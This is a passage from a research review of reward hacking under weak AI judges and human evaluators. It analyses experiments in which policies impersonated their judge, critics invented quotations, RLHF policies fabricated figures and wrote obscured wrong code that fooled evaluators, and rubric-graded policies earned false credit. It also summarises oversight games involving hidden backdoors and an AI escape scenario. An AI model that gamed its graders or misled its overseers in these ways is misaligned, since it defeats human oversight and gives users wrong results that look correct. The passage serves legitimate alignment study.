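| Game | Adversary's task | Adversary's rating as ability rises | Overseer's rating as ability rises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Avoid detection among five other players | Rises | Rises faster |
| Debate | Argue for an assigned answer before a judge | Flat | Rises |
| Backdoor Code | Hide a malicious change in a program | Rises steeply | Nearly flat |
| Wargames | Escape from a fictional AI company | Mostly flat | Rises |

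Debate and Wargames therefore look more like cases where the judge's own accuracy sets how far hacking goes. In Backdoor Code, the adversary's ability mattered most, but mainly because more capable models wrote more backdoors that worked. Their working backdoors were no more likely to get past the overseer than those written by less capable models.

Engels and colleagues also estimated how often oversight would succeed across a gap of 400 points in general ability, with the best number of intermediate overseers. The estimates were 9.4% for Wargames, 10.0% for Backdoor Code, 13.5% for Mafia and 51.7% for Debate, where a judge guessing at random would be right half the time.

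These figures don't carry over directly to reward hacking, because the adversaries were following a prompt, whereas a policy in reinforcement learning is trained against its overseer. The formula is more useful for showing that evidence of a gap effect in one task doesn't establish a gap effect in another.

### A judge that the policy overtakes

The judge that Kenton and colleagues used solved 66.7% of the held-out problems itself, and the policy soon overtook it. To measure hacking, they compared the judge's verdicts with the answer key and calculated the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC):

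MCC = (TP·TN − FP·FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)).

Here TP and FP count the correct and wrong answers the judge accepts, and TN and FN count the wrong and correct answers it rejects. The MCC is 1 when the verdicts are perfect and 0 when they are unrelated to correctness. The researchers defined reward hacking as a fall in the MCC during training.

These invented cases show what can lower it:

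| Case | Answers that are correct | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60% | 90% | 30% | 0.62 |
| After hacking | 60% | 95% | 80% | 0.23 |
| Better policy, same judge error rates | 90% | 90% | 30% | 0.49 |

In the last case, the MCC falls because wrong answers have become rare, even though the judge is no easier to fool. This probably had little effect in the actual experiment, since with the error rates in the table, a rise in accuracy from 65% to 73% would lower the MCC by only about 0.01.

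The judge's MCC fell steadily when it graded the policy's answers without help. The policy's accuracy on held-out problems peaked at 72.6%, about six points above the judge's own accuracy, so the policy kept improving for a while after it became better at the task than the judge.

Although the judge's weights were frozen, its written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of the policy's answers contained text that impersonated the judge or another participant. A frozen judge's accuracy is therefore not fixed, because the policy can learn to write answers that the judge examines less carefully.

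To weaken the judge further, the researchers turned off its step-by-step reasoning and limited its assessment to fewer than fifty words. The policy then hacked it faster. Both explanations predict this, since the change lowered the judge's accuracy and increased the policy's advantage over the judge.

The paper's abstract says reward hacking "worsens precisely when the judge is weaker than the policy". The experiment doesn't test that claim, because no run kept the judge stronger than the policy for comparison. The pace of hacking also depended on the number of training problems, which neither account includes. The policy hacked sooner with only a fifth of them. The researchers suggest that a judge's mistakes are similar from problem to problem, whereas mathematical skill is more specific to each problem, so a policy can learn to exploit the judge from relatively few examples.

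### What debate changed

Kenton and colleagues tested debate as a way to help a weak judge. One model acts as both the generator, which solves the problem, and the critic, which argues that the solution is wrong. The judge reads the solution and the criticism. If six of its eight votes go to the generator, the generator's reward is 0.75 and the critic's is 0.25. Training improves the model in both roles at once.

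| Source of reward | Peak accuracy on held-out problems | Lower end of the 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% | 71.7% |
| Judge with debate | 74.7% | 73.7% |
| Answer key | 77.3% | 75.9% |

Debate recovered 2.1 of the 4.7 percentage points (45%) separating training on the judge alone from training on the answer key. Accuracy also stayed near its peak, and the judge's MCC remained stable for much longer. This stability matters more to developers who have no answer key to use in deciding when to stop training.

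The comparison combines three runs with the judge alone, four debate runs with different settings, and one run with the answer key. The researchers estimated a 99.9% probability that debate had the higher peak, but they acknowledge that this overstates the certainty because the calculation treated several answers to the same problem as independent.

A further round, in which the generator answered the critic, helped with the weakened judge but brought no benefit with the normal judge. The weakened judge with this rebuttal led to nearly the same accuracy as the normal judge with a critique alone. The weakened judge's MCC fell at a similar rate but started lower. All these runs started from the same model weights, so neither the initial capability gap nor the judge's unaided accuracy can fully determine how far hacking goes. It also depends on what help the judge receives, and in debate some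 of that help comes from the stronger model.

The critic can hack the judge too. In early runs without a word limit, its critiques grew long and it won on almost every problem, whether or not the solution was wrong. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this but left less room to explain subtle errors. Against the weakened judge, the critic often made up quotations or errors, and the judge often accepted them. The researchers think debate training will probably lead to judge hacking unless developers restrict the players. They also describe a concurrent experiment by Wells and others in which debate raised accuracy but judge hacking got worse.

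In another test, they trained the critic with the answer key. It learned to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones reasonably well, but was slow to learn how to convince the judge of the right verdict. A more capable assistant may therefore help little if the judge cannot recognize when the assistant is right. Two simpler remedies, asking the judge to choose between two solutions and requiring numbered steps, did worse than the judge alone. These results all come from mathematics problems with checkable final answers, and debate may work less well where correctness is a matter of judgment.

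### Twelve pairings of policy and judge

Wang ran a partly crossed experiment on GSM8K. Four judges each graded both a 0.5- and a 1.5-billion-parameter policy. Three more judges graded only the smaller policy, and one graded only the larger, for a total of 12 judge-policy pairings and 42 training runs. The study is a single-author preprint, and Wang directed an AI model that performed the computations and prepared the manuscript.

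Each judge read a problem and a solution without a reference answer, and the policy's reward came from how strongly the judge favoured "Yes" over "No" when asked whether the final answer was correct. Wang's measures of onset and depth both use the rise in the judge's false-positive rate (FPR) from its value before training, FPR₀, as a fraction of the largest possible rise:

h = (FPR − FPR₀) / (1 − FPR₀).

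For example, if a judge accepts 27% of wrong answers at first and 86% later, h is 0.59/0.73, or about 0.81. The onset of hacking is the first step at which h reaches a threshold and stays there for two consecutive five-step windows. Wang chose a threshold of 0.5 in advance for the main comparison and also used 0.3. The depth of hacking is the average of h from step 101 to step 150.

To compare the judge with the policy, Wang calculated

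judge's lead = logit(AUC) − logit(policy's accuracy), where logit(p) = log(p / (1 − p)).

Both figures are from before training. Wang calls this difference the capability gap, so a larger gap here means a judge further ahead. The gap account predicts that a larger lead should make hacking start later, or at least no sooner. In two comparisons that Wang specified before the relevant runs, the opposite happened:

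| Policy | Qwen2.5 judge | Judge's lead | Steps to h = 0.3 | Steps to h = 0.5 | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 3 billion | 2.40 | 17.4 | 25.8 | 0.82 |
| 1.5 billion | 7 billion | 1.49 | 44.8 | 89.9 | 0.41 |
| 0.5 billion | 1.5 billion | 1.76 | 14.0 | 19.4 | 0.98 |
| 1.5 billion | 3 billion | 0.99 | 22.5 | 37.0 | 0.65 |

In the upper pair of rows, the judge with the larger lead reached h = 0.5 about 3.5 times sooner. That figure probably exaggerates the difference, because h levelled off near 0.5 with the 7-billion-parameter judge, so small variations could delay the crossing by many steps. At h = 0.3, the ratio was 2.6. The lower pair of rows shows a smaller difference in the same direction.

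A supporter of the gap account could object that the lead is an arbitrary measure because it subtracts skill at solving from skill at judging. Giving the policy's accuracy less weight could reverse which judge has the larger lead. But for the upper pair, that weight would have to fall to about a fifth of its current value, and the gap would then mostly reflect the judge's own accuracy.

The same experiment also shows what happened when each judge graded a larger policy:

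| Judge | AUC, 0.5 → 1.5 billion policy | Steps to h = 0.3 | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 0.740 → 0.677 | 14.0 → 17.0 | 0.98 → 0.97 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 0.762 → 0.697 | 18.7 → 34.4 | 0.83 → 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 0.844 → 0.808 | 17.4 → 22.5 | 0.82 → 0.65 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 0.885 → 0.873 | 49.4 → 44.8 | 0.37 → 0.41 |

The larger policy did not clearly hack any of the four judges more deeply, even though every judge had a smaller lead over it and a lower AUC when ranking its answers before training, both of which would suggest deeper hacking. It also took longer to reach h = 0.3 with three of the judges. The small increase in depth with the 7-billion-parameter judge disappeared after Wang corrected for right answers that the grading program had misread.

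The larger policy solved more problems honestly, but that can't fully explain the pattern, which was similar on 324 problems that both policies had failed in every sample before training. On those problems, depth with the 3-billion-parameter judge was 0.83 for the smaller policy and 0.66 for the larger one.

### How well does a judge's accuracy predict depth?

Across the 12 pairings, the rank correlation between a judge's initial AUC and the depth of hacking was −0.69, with a 95% interval from −0.94 to −0.14. More accurate judges tended to accept a smaller share of the wrong answers they had not already been accepting. The correlation between depth and the judge's lead was −0.30, with an interval from −0.80 to 0.34.

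Wang could not formally separate the two accounts, because the interval for the difference between the two correlations runs from −0.95 to 0.00, although the correlations appear to clearly favor the judge account. For any one policy, the lead is the logit of the AUC minus a constant, so both measures rank the judges in the same order. Only a comparison between two policies can distinguish the measures. The intervals are also too narrow because they treat the pairings as independent, although many share a judge or a policy. Neither measure's correlation with onset was clearly different from zero.

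Judges of similar size differed greatly. These three graded the 0.5-billion-parameter policy:

| Judge | AUC at the start | Depth |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 0.885 | 0.37 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 0.842 | 0.67 |
| OLMo 2, 7 billion | 0.829 | 0.85 |

Ranking the three judges by AUC gave the correct order of hacking depth, but this would happen by chance one time in six. AUC was also a poor guide to the size of the differences, since the Llama and OLMo judges had almost the same AUC but quite different depths. Within each of the three model families, the larger judge was hacked less deeply, which agrees with Gao and colleagues' finding that larger reward models help.

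Training could fail even when the depth was low. None of the 12 pairings raised average accuracy on held-out problems by more than four percentage points at any time. Accuracy stayed about level with the best judge and fell sharply with the weakest judges. The 0.5-billion-parameter policy dropped from 33% to 2% with a 1-billion-parameter OLMo judge.

To test whether the judge rewards caused the lack of improvement, Wang repeated the training with the answer key as the reward. The 1.5-billion-parameter policy gained 5.4 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 1.3 to 9.6, so the judge reward explains this policy's earlier lack of improvement. The 0.5-billion-parameter policy gained 2.2 points, with an interval from −1.5 to 5.9, so its lack of improvement under a judge could be due to the short training recipe. This control used only two runs per policy.

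Answers sampled during training became more accurate in 11 of the 12 pairings, which a developer could mistake for learning. In the four of these pairings that Wang checked, the policy was mostly producing its most likely answer more often. Those answers had been more accurate than its random samples from the start, and their accuracy did not detectably improve.

Only one judge was smaller than its policy. Wang first considered a 0.5-billion-parameter judge from the same family as the 1.5-billion-parameter policy, but its AUC of 0.581 was below the preset minimum of 0.60. The replacement, Qwen3-0.6B, came from a different family and solved problems about as well as the policy. At h = 0.3, the policy hacked this judge no sooner than it hacked the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 judge (18.0 steps against 17.0), and to about the same depth (0.98 against 0.97). These results give no sign of a gap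 effect, but a depth of 0.97 leaves almost no room for deeper hacking, and the change of family could hide any effect of size.

The other limits are considerable. No policy had more than 1.5 billion parameters, and each pairing had only two to four runs. The experiment used one set of easy mathematics problems, judges that gave verdicts without reasoning, and no KL penalty. It also tested only two policy sizes, so it can't rule out a sudden change at larger sizes, like those Pan and colleagues found with hand-written rewards.

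### Hacking without a gap

Other experiments show that a policy does not have to be more capable than its judge to hack it. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, trained Qwen3 models on their own verdicts, so the policy and the judge began as the same model. With a 4-billion-parameter model that had to answer without writing out its reasoning, the share of answers the judge accepted rose from 72% to 94% while accuracy stayed near 20%. Training also made the policy better at fooling larger judges not used in training. A 14-billion-parameter judge accepted 57% of the policy's wrong answers before training and 77% afterwards. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, found that an 8-billion-parameter policy could learn to fool much stronger judges.

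Zhou also explains why a weaker policy can have a larger proxy–gold gap. If accuracy is a, and the judge's false-positive and false-negative rates are FPR and FNR, then

share accepted − accuracy = (1 − a)·FPR − a·FNR ≤ 1 − a.

The judge can overstate accuracy by at most the share of answers that are wrong. One policy had 21% accuracy before training, so the limit was 79 percentage points, and the overstatement reached 74. A model of the same size that could write out its reasoning started at 84% accuracy, so the limit was 16 points, and the overstatement was 9. A more capable policy therefore leaves less room for overstatement on the same problems. This limit doesn't apply to Wang's measure of depth, which counts only wrong answers.

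How a judge reaches its verdict can matter more than how capable it is. In Zhou's experiment, a judge told to recompute the solution still accepted 71.9% of wrong answers. When it had to commit to its own answer before comparing it with the policy's, it accepted only 1.2% of them. This works because a judge that answers independently accepts a wrong answer only if it makes the same mistake.

A judge that accepts only answers matching its own will reject correct answers to problems it can't solve. Its skill at the task then becomes a limit, because the policy would earn no reward for surpassing the judge. The capability gap would cause false negatives instead of false positives.

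A third account, from *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026), focuses on particular mistakes. They found that the mistake a policy exploits first depends on how often the policy already produces it multiplied by how often the judge accepts it. A judge's general accuracy predicted exploitation poorly, and the more accurate of two related verifiers was exploited more often. They trained only one 1.5-billion-parameter policy and added the mistakes to its initial training, so the result doesn't show how capability changes the mistakes a policy makes. But their finding could explain why judges with similar AUCs in Wang's study had such different depths. The AUC averages over all the answers in a sample, while training concentrates on the few kinds of mistake that the judge accepts most readily.

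### The missing experiment

Together, these studies support choosing a more accurate judge even when the current one is already more capable than the policy. They give no reason to rely on a judge merely because it is larger or better at the task. They also don't show that a capability gap is harmless, because nobody has compared policies of different skill against a judge that is clearly worse than all of them. Raychev and colleagues paired an 8-billion-parameter policy with a 4-billion-parameter judge, but stories have no correct answers to check against, so they could not measure how many wrong answers the judge accepted.

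A better test would use at least three policies and three judges from one model family, on problems hard enough that every policy often fails. Some judges should be worse at solving these problems than every policy, and others should be better. Before training, the experimenter would record how well each judge solves the problems, along with its AUC and false-positive rate on each policy's answers. The most important comparisons would be between policies of different skill trained against the same judge, with hacking measured on problems none of them can solve, and between judges that rank a policy's answers equally well but differ in how many problems they can solve. If the judge's accuracy sets how far hacking goes, neither difference in skill should affect it.

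The second comparison may be hard to arrange, because judges that are bad at solving problems also tend to be bad at judging answers, as Wang's rejected 0.5-billion-parameter judge was. An experimenter could get around this by training a small judge to check answers, or by giving a weak judge more time to reason. Computing time is less of an obstacle at small scale. Four runs of Wang's smaller policy against one judge took between 2.5 and 4.4 hours on an A100 GPU. Policies capable enough to outclass a competent judge would take far more computing to train, but a small experiment could show whether the gap has any effect worth pursuing.

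## Do policies learn errors that human or weak labellers never flagged?

Policies keep errors that their labellers miss, and training can also make their wrong answers harder for people to catch. The best-known human experiment on this second effect had serious problems in its training setup, so it shows that the effect can happen but not how often ordinary training causes it. The experiments don't show that policies intend to mislead anyone.

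### When the labels themselves are wrong

Gao and colleagues' experiment left out errors in the labels themselves, because the gold reward model both wrote the labels and measured the result. With human labels, the proxy–gold gap has two parts:

proxy reward − true quality = (proxy reward − labellers' judgment) + (labellers' judgment − true quality).

A larger reward model or more comparisons can reduce only the first part.

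The damage from the second part depends on whether labellers make the same mistakes as one another. Suppose, with invented numbers, that labellers compare a correct answer with a wrong one 1,000 times, and that in 100 of these pairs the wrong answer cites an invented statistic. One group of labellers picks the wrong answer by accident 20% of the time, whatever the answers contain. Another group errs on only 5% of the ordinary pairs, but the invented statistic fools them 80% of the time. If a correct answer scores 0, a Bradley–Terry reward model that fits each group's choices exactly gives these scores:

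| Labellers | Wrong labels overall | Ordinary wrong answer | Wrong answer with the statistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 20% | −1.39 | −1.39 |
| Shared errors | 12.5% | −2.94 | +1.39 |

The second group makes fewer mistakes, but its reward model scores invented statistics higher than correct answers. With a KL penalty of weight 1, the formula for the optimal policy implies that training would multiply the odds of an invented statistic against a correct answer by 4. With a weight of 0.1, it would multiply them by about a million. More labels from the same people would only make the estimate of the wrong score more precise.

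Random errors bring the scores closer together but usually don't change their order. They can reverse it when a feature appears in very few comparisons. If only five pairs contained the statistic, labellers with a 20% error rate would have about a 6% chance of preferring it in most of them. A reward model learns about many rare features, so a policy may still find some that were ranked wrongly by chance, but more labels would correct these. This fits Aouad and colleagues' finding that gold reward kept growing with the number of comparisons even when they flipped a third of the labels at random.

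Shared errors are also hard to detect, because the people who label the test set usually make them too. In the example, a reward model that has learned the second group's mistake agrees with 93.5% of that group's labels, while one that ranks every pair correctly agrees with only 87.5%. A developer who chose by accuracy on those labels would choose the worse reward model.

### Errors that the policy already makes

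A policy usually learns to imitate demonstrations before any reward model is involved, and it can learn the demonstrators' mistakes. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) studied this by training strong models on weaker models' labels for classification tasks. The strong models often outperformed their supervisors, but a central concern was that they could imitate their supervisors' mistakes.

*Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision* (Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt, 2025) tested whether preference comparisons can remove such mistakes when the comparisons are also unreliable. A small model (2 or 7 billion parameters) wrote demonstrations for a larger one (7 or 70 billion) to imitate. Another version of the small model then chose one answer from each pair the larger model produced. The tasks were school mathematics (GSM8K), database queries,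 and following instructions while refusing unsafe ones.

The experiment used DPO, which makes the larger model its own implicit reward model. Reward model size was therefore not the limitation, which makes this a fairly clean test of the effect of weak labels.

After imitating the small models' demonstrations, the larger models did better than the small models but worse than when trained on correct demonstrations. DPO on the small models' comparisons then helped little or not at all, and sometimes made performance worse. On GSM8K, DPO did improve the same flawed starting model when the comparisons came from an oracle that knew the answers.

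The KL penalty explains part of the failure. With a small penalty, the policy overoptimized the unreliable comparisons and lost accuracy. A large penalty prevented this but kept the policy too close to its starting point to unlearn its mistakes. Only a narrow range of penalties in between gave any gain. With the oracle's comparisons, the smallest penalties worked best.

These results include some protection against bad labels, because Ye and colleagues kept only the 15% of comparisons in which the small model was most confident. In one GSM8K setting, a round of DPO gave 36% accuracy with this selection and 32% with all the comparisons.

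They describe the errors of small models and hurried people as mostly systematic, arising from faulty reasoning or social bias. Their setup probably made the errors more alike than usual, because the demonstrations and comparisons were based on the same small model. It would tend to miss the same mistakes when comparing that it made when demonstrating.

Even so, the comparisons contained useful information that DPO failed to extract. The paper's alternative, iterative label refinement, uses comparisons to repair the demonstrations. Two models each train on a different half of the demonstrations and then answer the prompts in the other half, which makes them less likely to repeat memorized mistakes. The labeller compares each new answer with the existing demonstration, and the preferred one goes into the dataset, with at most 15% of the demonstrations replaced per round. A fresh model then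 trains on the repaired data.

Refinement did better than DPO in all four settings, although it moved the model further from its starting point, as measured by KL divergence. Replacing demonstrations without consulting the labeller made performance worse.

Ye and colleagues repeated the experiment with people, who had one to two minutes to write each of 1,000 demonstrations and up to a minute for each comparison. One person explained "random forest", a machine-learning method, as a forest missing from maps, but another later chose the model's correct explanation instead. Refinement again did better than DPO, which improved quickly under a weak penalty and then levelled off. But the results looked most like the simulations with reliable comparisons, so the time limit probably didn't make people's comparisons very unreliable.

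These experiments support the claim that a policy keeps errors its labellers can't recognize, at least under DPO. They did not include reinforcement learning with a separate reward model. They measured answer quality, but not whether the remaining wrong answers had become more convincing to the labeller.

### New errors that get past people

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured this directly with human evaluators, comparing policies before and after reinforcement learning on two tasks with known answers. (Wen, Lou and colleagues, who studied reward-model accuracy, are a different group.)

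In the reading task, a 7-billion-parameter policy chose between two answers to a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. One reward model learned from people's evaluations of these arguments, and another from users' general preferences on Chatbot Arena. In the programming task, another 7-billion-parameter policy wrote solutions to algorithmic problems. There was too little human data to train a reward model, so the reward was 1 if a program passed the two simplest tests and 0 otherwise. The researchers chose this rule because people in a pilot study mostly checked programs with a few simple tests.

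Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes per question and could see the passage. Ten students with programming experience had ten minutes per program and could run it on their own tests. The evaluators earned more money for correct judgments and did not know whether an output came from the model before or after training.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval, in percentage points | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs approved |
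|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. After the policy was trained with the task-specific reward model, evaluators judged its answers less accurately than chance. The last column covers only questions that the policy got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which questions it failed can't explain the rise. Evaluators did not put in less effort either, since they used the full three minutes for both versions of the policy in the reading task and spent slightly longer on programs written after training.

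Even before training, the policy invented evidence, but often clumsily. After training, it supported a wrong answer about open-access publishing with made-up economic figures, and an evaluator cited those figures as a reason to agree. It also contradicted itself less often, quoted the passage selectively, and made errors of cause and effect that were harder to notice.

Wrong programs became harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more complicated branching. They also contained fewer of the obvious bugs that evaluators looked for first. One passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. The earlier policy's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests, but its clearer structure made the error easy to find.

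When Wen and colleagues used true correctness as the reward instead, the policies became more accurate and the share of wrong outputs that evaluators approved rose much less. Imperfections in the reward, rather than reinforcement learning by itself, therefore seem to matter.

### What the critics found

*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, began as an attempt to build on this work. Their reproduced policies gave the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time. The original researchers' released model from before reinforcement learning already chose B in 88.5% of cases.

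A likely reason is that the code cut each passage to fewer than 500 tokens before giving it to the policy. GPT-4o judged that 86–88% of the shortened passages no longer contained enough information to determine the answer. The reward models received the question, the possible answers and the argument, but not the passage. Since the policy usually could not determine the right answer and the reward models could not check it, the main way to raise the reward was to argue more persuasively.

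Chandna and colleagues then repeated the experiment that used the general reward model. They gave both models the full passage, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, and had the policy reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original experiment.

They attribute the reward hacking entirely to the missing text, but their follow-up only partly supports this. When they removed the text again and kept the newer model and the reasoning, accuracy hardly rose above chance, but it no longer fell as the reward increased. The missing text therefore explains why the policy did not learn to answer correctly, but the fall in accuracy also depended on the model or the way it was prompted. Under the broader definition of reward hacking, a policy is still hacking if it earns more reward through better-sounding arguments while its accuracy stays at chance.

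The critique did not repeat the human evaluations, and it reran only one of the three settings because each run needed eight A100 GPUs for about three days. Its evidence against the programming result is weaker. The code behind that result cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable programs. *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, the version of the critique on the forum LessWrong, says it would be somewhat surprising if this explained most of the programming effect.

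In a reply included in the forum version, the original researchers argue that shortening text is common in popular training software, and that they withheld the passage from the task-specific reward model to imitate people who have no time to check a long article. They stand by their claim that the result was unintended, but say intent is a matter of degree. A reader responded that the original paper presents its setup as standard practice, and that later papers cite it as a natural example.

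The critics also say that the original paper never mentions the missing information. An appendix table does list the reward models' inputs without the passage, but it also leaves the passage out of the policy's inputs, even though the policy received part of it. Readers therefore could not have learned from the table what each model saw.

People who had the passage approved more of the wrong answers after training, and the criticism doesn't change that. But it does mean a developer who gave the models the full text might not see the same effect. The experiment that used true correctness as the reward can't settle this, because it replaced a reward assigned without any way to check the answer with one based on the known correct answer.

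The reading experiment also doesn't isolate label errors. The labellers for the task-specific reward model had information that the model lacked, so it could reward false arguments that they would have rejected. The programming experiment comes closer, because the reward and the evaluators both relied on simple tests. But the researchers wrote that weakness into the reward instead of letting a model learn it from labels.

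The results support the claim that a policy can learn new errors that people miss, most clearly in the programming task. They provide little evidence about capability gaps, because each task had one policy size and the evaluators were probably better readers than a 7-billion-parameter model. The evaluators' main disadvantage was having too little time to check the policy's work. Chandna and colleagues accept the general risk and note that it has already appeared in deployed systems trained on feedback from users rather than paid annotators. Policies trained against AI judges can learn such errors too.

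### Does the policy aim to mislead?

To mislead its labellers deliberately, a policy would need to represent what they can check and choose its errors on that basis. More convincing mistakes are not enough to show this, since training can produce a policy that exploits its grader without any such representation, as Wahi notes.

Yang, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Super(ficial)-alignment*, claim to have found deception by strong models trained on weak models' labels. They trained models to prefer the more harmless of two answers, then added a conflicting goal and recorded which cases the strong model newly got wrong. They counted a case as known to a model if a version trained on correct labels gave the right answer at least 75% confidence. Then

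deception score = new errors on cases the strong model knows and the weak one does not / all new errors.

The score was about 0.2 or higher in every reward-modelling pairing, sometimes above 0.5, and it rose as the capability gap widened. The researchers interpret this as strong models recognising what their supervisors don't know and choosing to make errors there.

A simpler explanation is that the weak model's labels provide less resistance to the conflicting goal in those cases. In one version of the experiment, the added goal penalizes the strong model only when its confidence in the harmless answer, M, is below one half. If the weak model's confidence is w, the loss on one example is then

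−w log M − (1.5 − w) log(1 − M),

which is lowest at M = w/1.5. That value is below one half only if w is below 0.75. With w = 0.6, the strong model's confidence can settle at 0.4, on the wrong side. With w = 0.9, training pushes it above one half, where the penalty disappears. So, taking each example separately, the added goal can hold the strong model in error only where the weak model's confidence is below 0.75, which is exactly how the study defines a case the weak model doesn't know.

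Real networks behave less neatly because training on one example affects others. Yang and colleagues found similar patterns with other confidence thresholds. Weaker labels would also produce these patterns, since lower confidence pushes the model less strongly toward the right answer. In the other version, the conflicting goal came from 4,000 examples of helpful answers. A strong model that has learned to copy its supervisor's confidence will give probabilities close to one half wherever the supervisor is unsure, so even a small disturbance can change its answer.

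Yang and colleagues recognized that stronger models know more cases, which alone would raise the deception score. They argue that this can't be the main cause because the score rose faster than the share of all cases that only the strong model knows. But the score can rise faster than that share without deception. Suppose the weak model knows only half of all cases, and new errors occur only in the other half, at the same rate whether or not the strong model knows the case. If the strong model knows 40% of that other half, the cases only it knows make up 20% of the total and the score is 0.4. If it knows 60%, they make up 30% and the score is 0.6. The score has risen by 20 percentage points and the share by only 10, but both have grown by half. Another explanation would be needed only if the score grew proportionally faster than the share.

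The researchers also trained on only the weak model's correct, confident labels, and the score did not fall, so wrong labels cannot be the sole cause. But this filtering also removes nearly all direct training on the cases where the weak model is unsure, leaving little to oppose the conflicting goal in those cases. The researchers also acknowledge that, in a test without any conflicting goal, they could not distinguish active deception from the effect of a larger share of wrong labels among the cases that stronger models know.

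These results therefore do not justify the word "deceive". The finding still matters for oversight because, whatever the cause, the errors fall where the supervisor is least able to notice them. An intermediate model may help. When the weak model supervised a medium-sized model, which then supervised the strong one, the score fell, though not to zero.

A better test would separate what the supervisor doesn't know from the quality of its labels. Researchers could start with correct labels and lower the confidence on randomly chosen cases, including many that the weak supervisor knows well. If the new errors moved to those cases, low-confidence labels would explain the pattern even if the strong model couldn't tell what its supervisor knows.

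Wen and colleagues don't demonstrate intent either. They used a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations, to detect incorrect programs. It worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code when it saw a trigger, but hardly better than chance on their own policy. The policy may have had no internal signal that its programs were wrong, or the probe may have missed one.

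To test for intent, researchers would need to change what the policy believes about its evaluators. They could ask it questions it can answer correctly, telling it in some cases that evaluators will have three minutes and in others that they will have unlimited time. If it gave wrong but convincing answers mainly when it expected a hurried evaluator, that would be much stronger evidence that it aimed to mislead.

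## Which mistakes of AI judges do policies learn to use?

Policies learn to write answers that a judge scores too highly. In recent experiments, policies met only part of a requirement, presented wrong results clearly and neatly, or claimed that their own answers were good. A more accurate judge makes fewer mistakes that a policy can exploit, but it can't fully make up for instructions that reward the wrong things.

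### False credit under a rubric

For open-ended questions, developers often give the judge a rubric, a list of weighted criteria written for one prompt. The judge marks each criterion as met or not met, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria it marks as met.

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter policy on medical and science questions using GRPO, which samples several answers to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. In each domain, one run used a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and another used a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three frontier models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) regraded the answers with the same rubrics, and its score was the gold reward.

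To separate learning from hacking, Mahmoud and colleagues looked at the criteria that the training judge credited at one checkpoint but had not credited 25 steps earlier:

exploitation rate = weight of newly credited criteria that all three panel members reject / weight of all newly credited criteria.

Suppose the judge newly credits four criteria, weighted 5, 3, 1 and 1, and the whole panel rejects the second and the last. The exploitation rate is then (3 + 1)/10, or 40%. A criterion that only one or two panel members reject does not count as exploited.

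| Domain | Training judge | Agreement with the panel before training | Exploitation rate during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | GPT-4o-mini | 82.9% | Rises from 39% to 65% |
| Medicine | GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1% | 15–21%, with no upward trend |
| Science | GPT-4o-mini | 75.8% | Rises from 63% to 75% |
| Science | GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1% | 19–28%, with no upward trend |

With the weak judge, the proxy reward rose sharply while the gold reward improved much less and then levelled off. With the strong judge, the two rewards stayed close together.

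The exploitation rate could rise even if the policy did not exploit the judge more. Answers vary from one checkpoint to the next, so a judge will credit some criteria for the first time by chance. Once a policy stops improving, these chance credits make up a larger share of new credits, and they may be wrong more often than credits the policy earned by learning. *Rubric Dropout* uses a related measure that avoids this problem by counting criteria that the training judge credits and a stronger judge rejects, whether or not the credit is new.

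Other evidence suggests that training with the weak judge did harm the policy. On HealthBench, a separate set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, the policy trained with the weak judge improved from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200 and then fell to 0.277. The policy trained with the strong judge reached 0.319 and finished at 0.316.

In the comparison of policy sizes mentioned earlier, Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the medical run with the weak judge, using policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters. With both, the exploitation rate again started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points. They used only one judge and one domain, and did not measure whether any policy was better than GPT-4o-mini at answering medical questions.

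Each setting had only one training run, so the results don't show how much the outcome varies by chance. The gold reward also comes from language models, which could make some of the same mistakes as the training judges. When Mahmoud and colleagues compared the graders with medical and science experts, GPT-OSS-120B matched the experts about as well as the panel members did, and GPT-4o-mini did somewhat worse. Some of the 15–28% under the strong judge may therefore be disagreement between equally good graders rather than hacking.

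### Three kinds of false credit

To find out what the judges were missing, the researchers had GPT-5.4 explain each of 53,447 false credits in one sentence, and had a smaller model sort the explanations. They found three kinds of mistake:

| Kind of mistake | Invented example | Share of false credits |
|---|---|---|
| The judge accepts part of a requirement | The criterion asks for a drug's main risk and a safer alternative, and the answer gives only the risk | 36.0% |
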